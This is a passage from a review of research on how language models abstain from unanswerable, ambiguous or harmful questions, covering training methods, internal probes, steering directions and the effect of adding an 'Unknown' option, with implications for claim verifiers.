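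Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found a cheap way to make the effect of such an instruction permanent. They use two copies of the same model. One sees an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and otherwise abstain, and the other doesn't. Training moves the second copy's word probabilities towards those of the first, so nobody has to label any answers. The researchers did this for ten steps on a single problem, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but leaves out the initial rate. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on 744 questions from mathematics, history and science:

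| Version | Abstains when it should | Abstains when it shouldn't | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| With the instruction | 74.8% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 0.9% | 90.0% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 3.2% | 87.1% |

Training on the same payphone problem with the missing rate restored brought no gain, so the model learns from the missing information. The choice of problem also matters, and the payphone problem worked unusually well. Of the six others that Li and Gu tried, four raised correct abstention to between 80% and 83%, with needless abstentions between 2.9% and 6.8%, and two had almost no effect. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B abstained less reliably after this training than with the instruction alone.

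The benefit carried over from arithmetic to history and graduate-level science. It is less clear whether the benefit would extend to false premises or ambiguous questions, because the main flaw in the test questions, as in the payphone problem, is missing information.

Tsvilodub and colleagues instead changed the reward in reinforcement learning. They had noticed that reasoning models usually mention the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carry on regardless. Their reward therefore penalises whatever comes afterwards:

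$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences earns 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns 0.92.

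In four small models, this reward raised recall on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 points. It also shortened reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points. However, a reward for correctness alone also improved abstention, while lowering accuracy by 2 points and barely shortening reasoning. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and both rewards gave credit for abstaining on them. Much of the improvement in abstention therefore probably comes from the training questions, while the penalty mainly reduces computation.

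### Signals inside the model

Li and Gu found that when Qwen3-4B explicitly identified a missing detail, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. This suggests that part of the problem is that models fail to abstain even after detecting missing information.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for the same pattern in the numbers a model computes internally. They trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from these numbers whether a maths problem was answerable. For five reasoning models, the probe became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and for most of them its accuracy was over 80% by the end, compared with 50% for guessing. Without help, the same models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in a related test.

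The researchers also interrupted the models and asked them to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The explanations were often correct, but this is weaker evidence that the models had noticed anything, because the request itself reveals that something is wrong. The researchers trained and tested the probe on problems from one artificial dataset, so it may partly detect traces of how the problems were altered.

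The signal is still useful in practice. Liu and colleagues built a system that monitors it during reasoning and then encourages the model to abstain. For R1 Distill Llama 8B, the rate of correct abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one percentage point.

It would be convenient if one internal signal covered every kind of abstention, because training on one kind would then improve the others. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, tested this for ambiguous questions, unknown facts and harmful requests. For each kind, they wrote 64 pairs of inputs that differ in one detail. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" makes it clear. If $\bar{x}^{+}$ is the model's average internal state on the inputs that call for abstention and $\bar{x}^{-}$ the average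 on the others, then

$$\text{abstention direction} = \frac{\bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-} \rVert}.$$

Adding this direction to the model's internal state makes it abstain more, and subtracting it makes it abstain less. The researchers compared the three directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen3-4B, the similarities were:

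- 0.19 between unknown facts and harmful requests
- 0.16 between ambiguity and unknown facts
- 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests

In a space with 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these signals do overlap, but only slightly. The overlap still has practical effects. When the researchers subtracted the direction for harmful requests, the model invented an actress for a character it had previously said it didn't recognise. Making a model less likely to refuse harmless requests could therefore also make it more likely to invent facts. Subtracting the direction for ambiguity barely changed refusals of harmful requests.

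The study covers only two small models. If the result generalizes, a model trained to admit ignorance would need separate training on ambiguous questions.

### When "unknown" is one of the options

Abstention also depends on how a question is put. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three small commercial models questions that all had an answer, then added "Unknown" as an extra option. In the true/false questions, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from given statements. They come from FLD, which uses artificial logic problems, and FOLIO, which uses ordinary language. The four-option questions come from four exam-style datasets:

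| Model | Chose "Unknown", FLD | Chose "Unknown", FOLIO | Highest rate on a four-option dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42.4% | 19.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 69.4% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.6% | 15.4% | 7.4% |

On average, the models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of the true/false questions, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The word itself hardly mattered, since the models chose "Cerulean" almost as often when the researchers offered it instead. One model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

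The comparison between the two formats is confounded because the questions differ too. The true/false questions test logical deduction, and "unknown" is the correct answer to other questions in both datasets, whereas it is never correct in the exams that supplied the four-option questions. Relabelling true, false and unknown as A, B and C changed the rate by at most 6.3 points, so the option labels are not the cause. Ling and colleagues did not test the same questions in both formats, which a fair comparison would require.

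Nor is every "Unknown" a mistake. When the researchers removed the option and asked the skipped questions again, the models got 66% right. If a model knows the answer to a share $\alpha$ of these questions and guesses the rest, then

$$0.66 = \alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha),$$

which gives $\alpha = 0.32$. About a third of the abstentions therefore hid an answer the model could work out, and the others are consistent with real uncertainty. The option was also useful where it belonged. On questions whose correct answer was "Unknown", the models chose it 85.1% of the time.

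This matters for claim checking because verifiers face almost the same choice, often with *not enough information* as a third verdict. Suppose a verifier behaves like these models on 1,000 claims, and the evidence settles 800 of them:

| Verdicts allowed | Right | Wrong | *Not enough information* on settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 635 | 365 | – |
| Three | 646 | 78 | 276 |

The third verdict, *not enough information*, is worth having because it removes almost four fifths of the wrong verdicts and barely changes the number of right ones. However, 276 settled claims also receive this label. They make up 62% of all the claims that receive it, so the label would be a poor sign that the evidence is lacking.

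The effect was found on logic puzzles and may differ for real claims or for a verifier fine-tuned on three labels. It also shrinks in larger models. In Google's Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning made the two smallest models choose "Unknown" more often but hardly affected the two largest. Developers of a small verifier should still measure how often it returns *not enough information* on claims that the evidence settles. If they add a third verdict to a verifier that had two, they will need to reset its confidence threshold, and accuracy scores from before and after the change will not be comparable.
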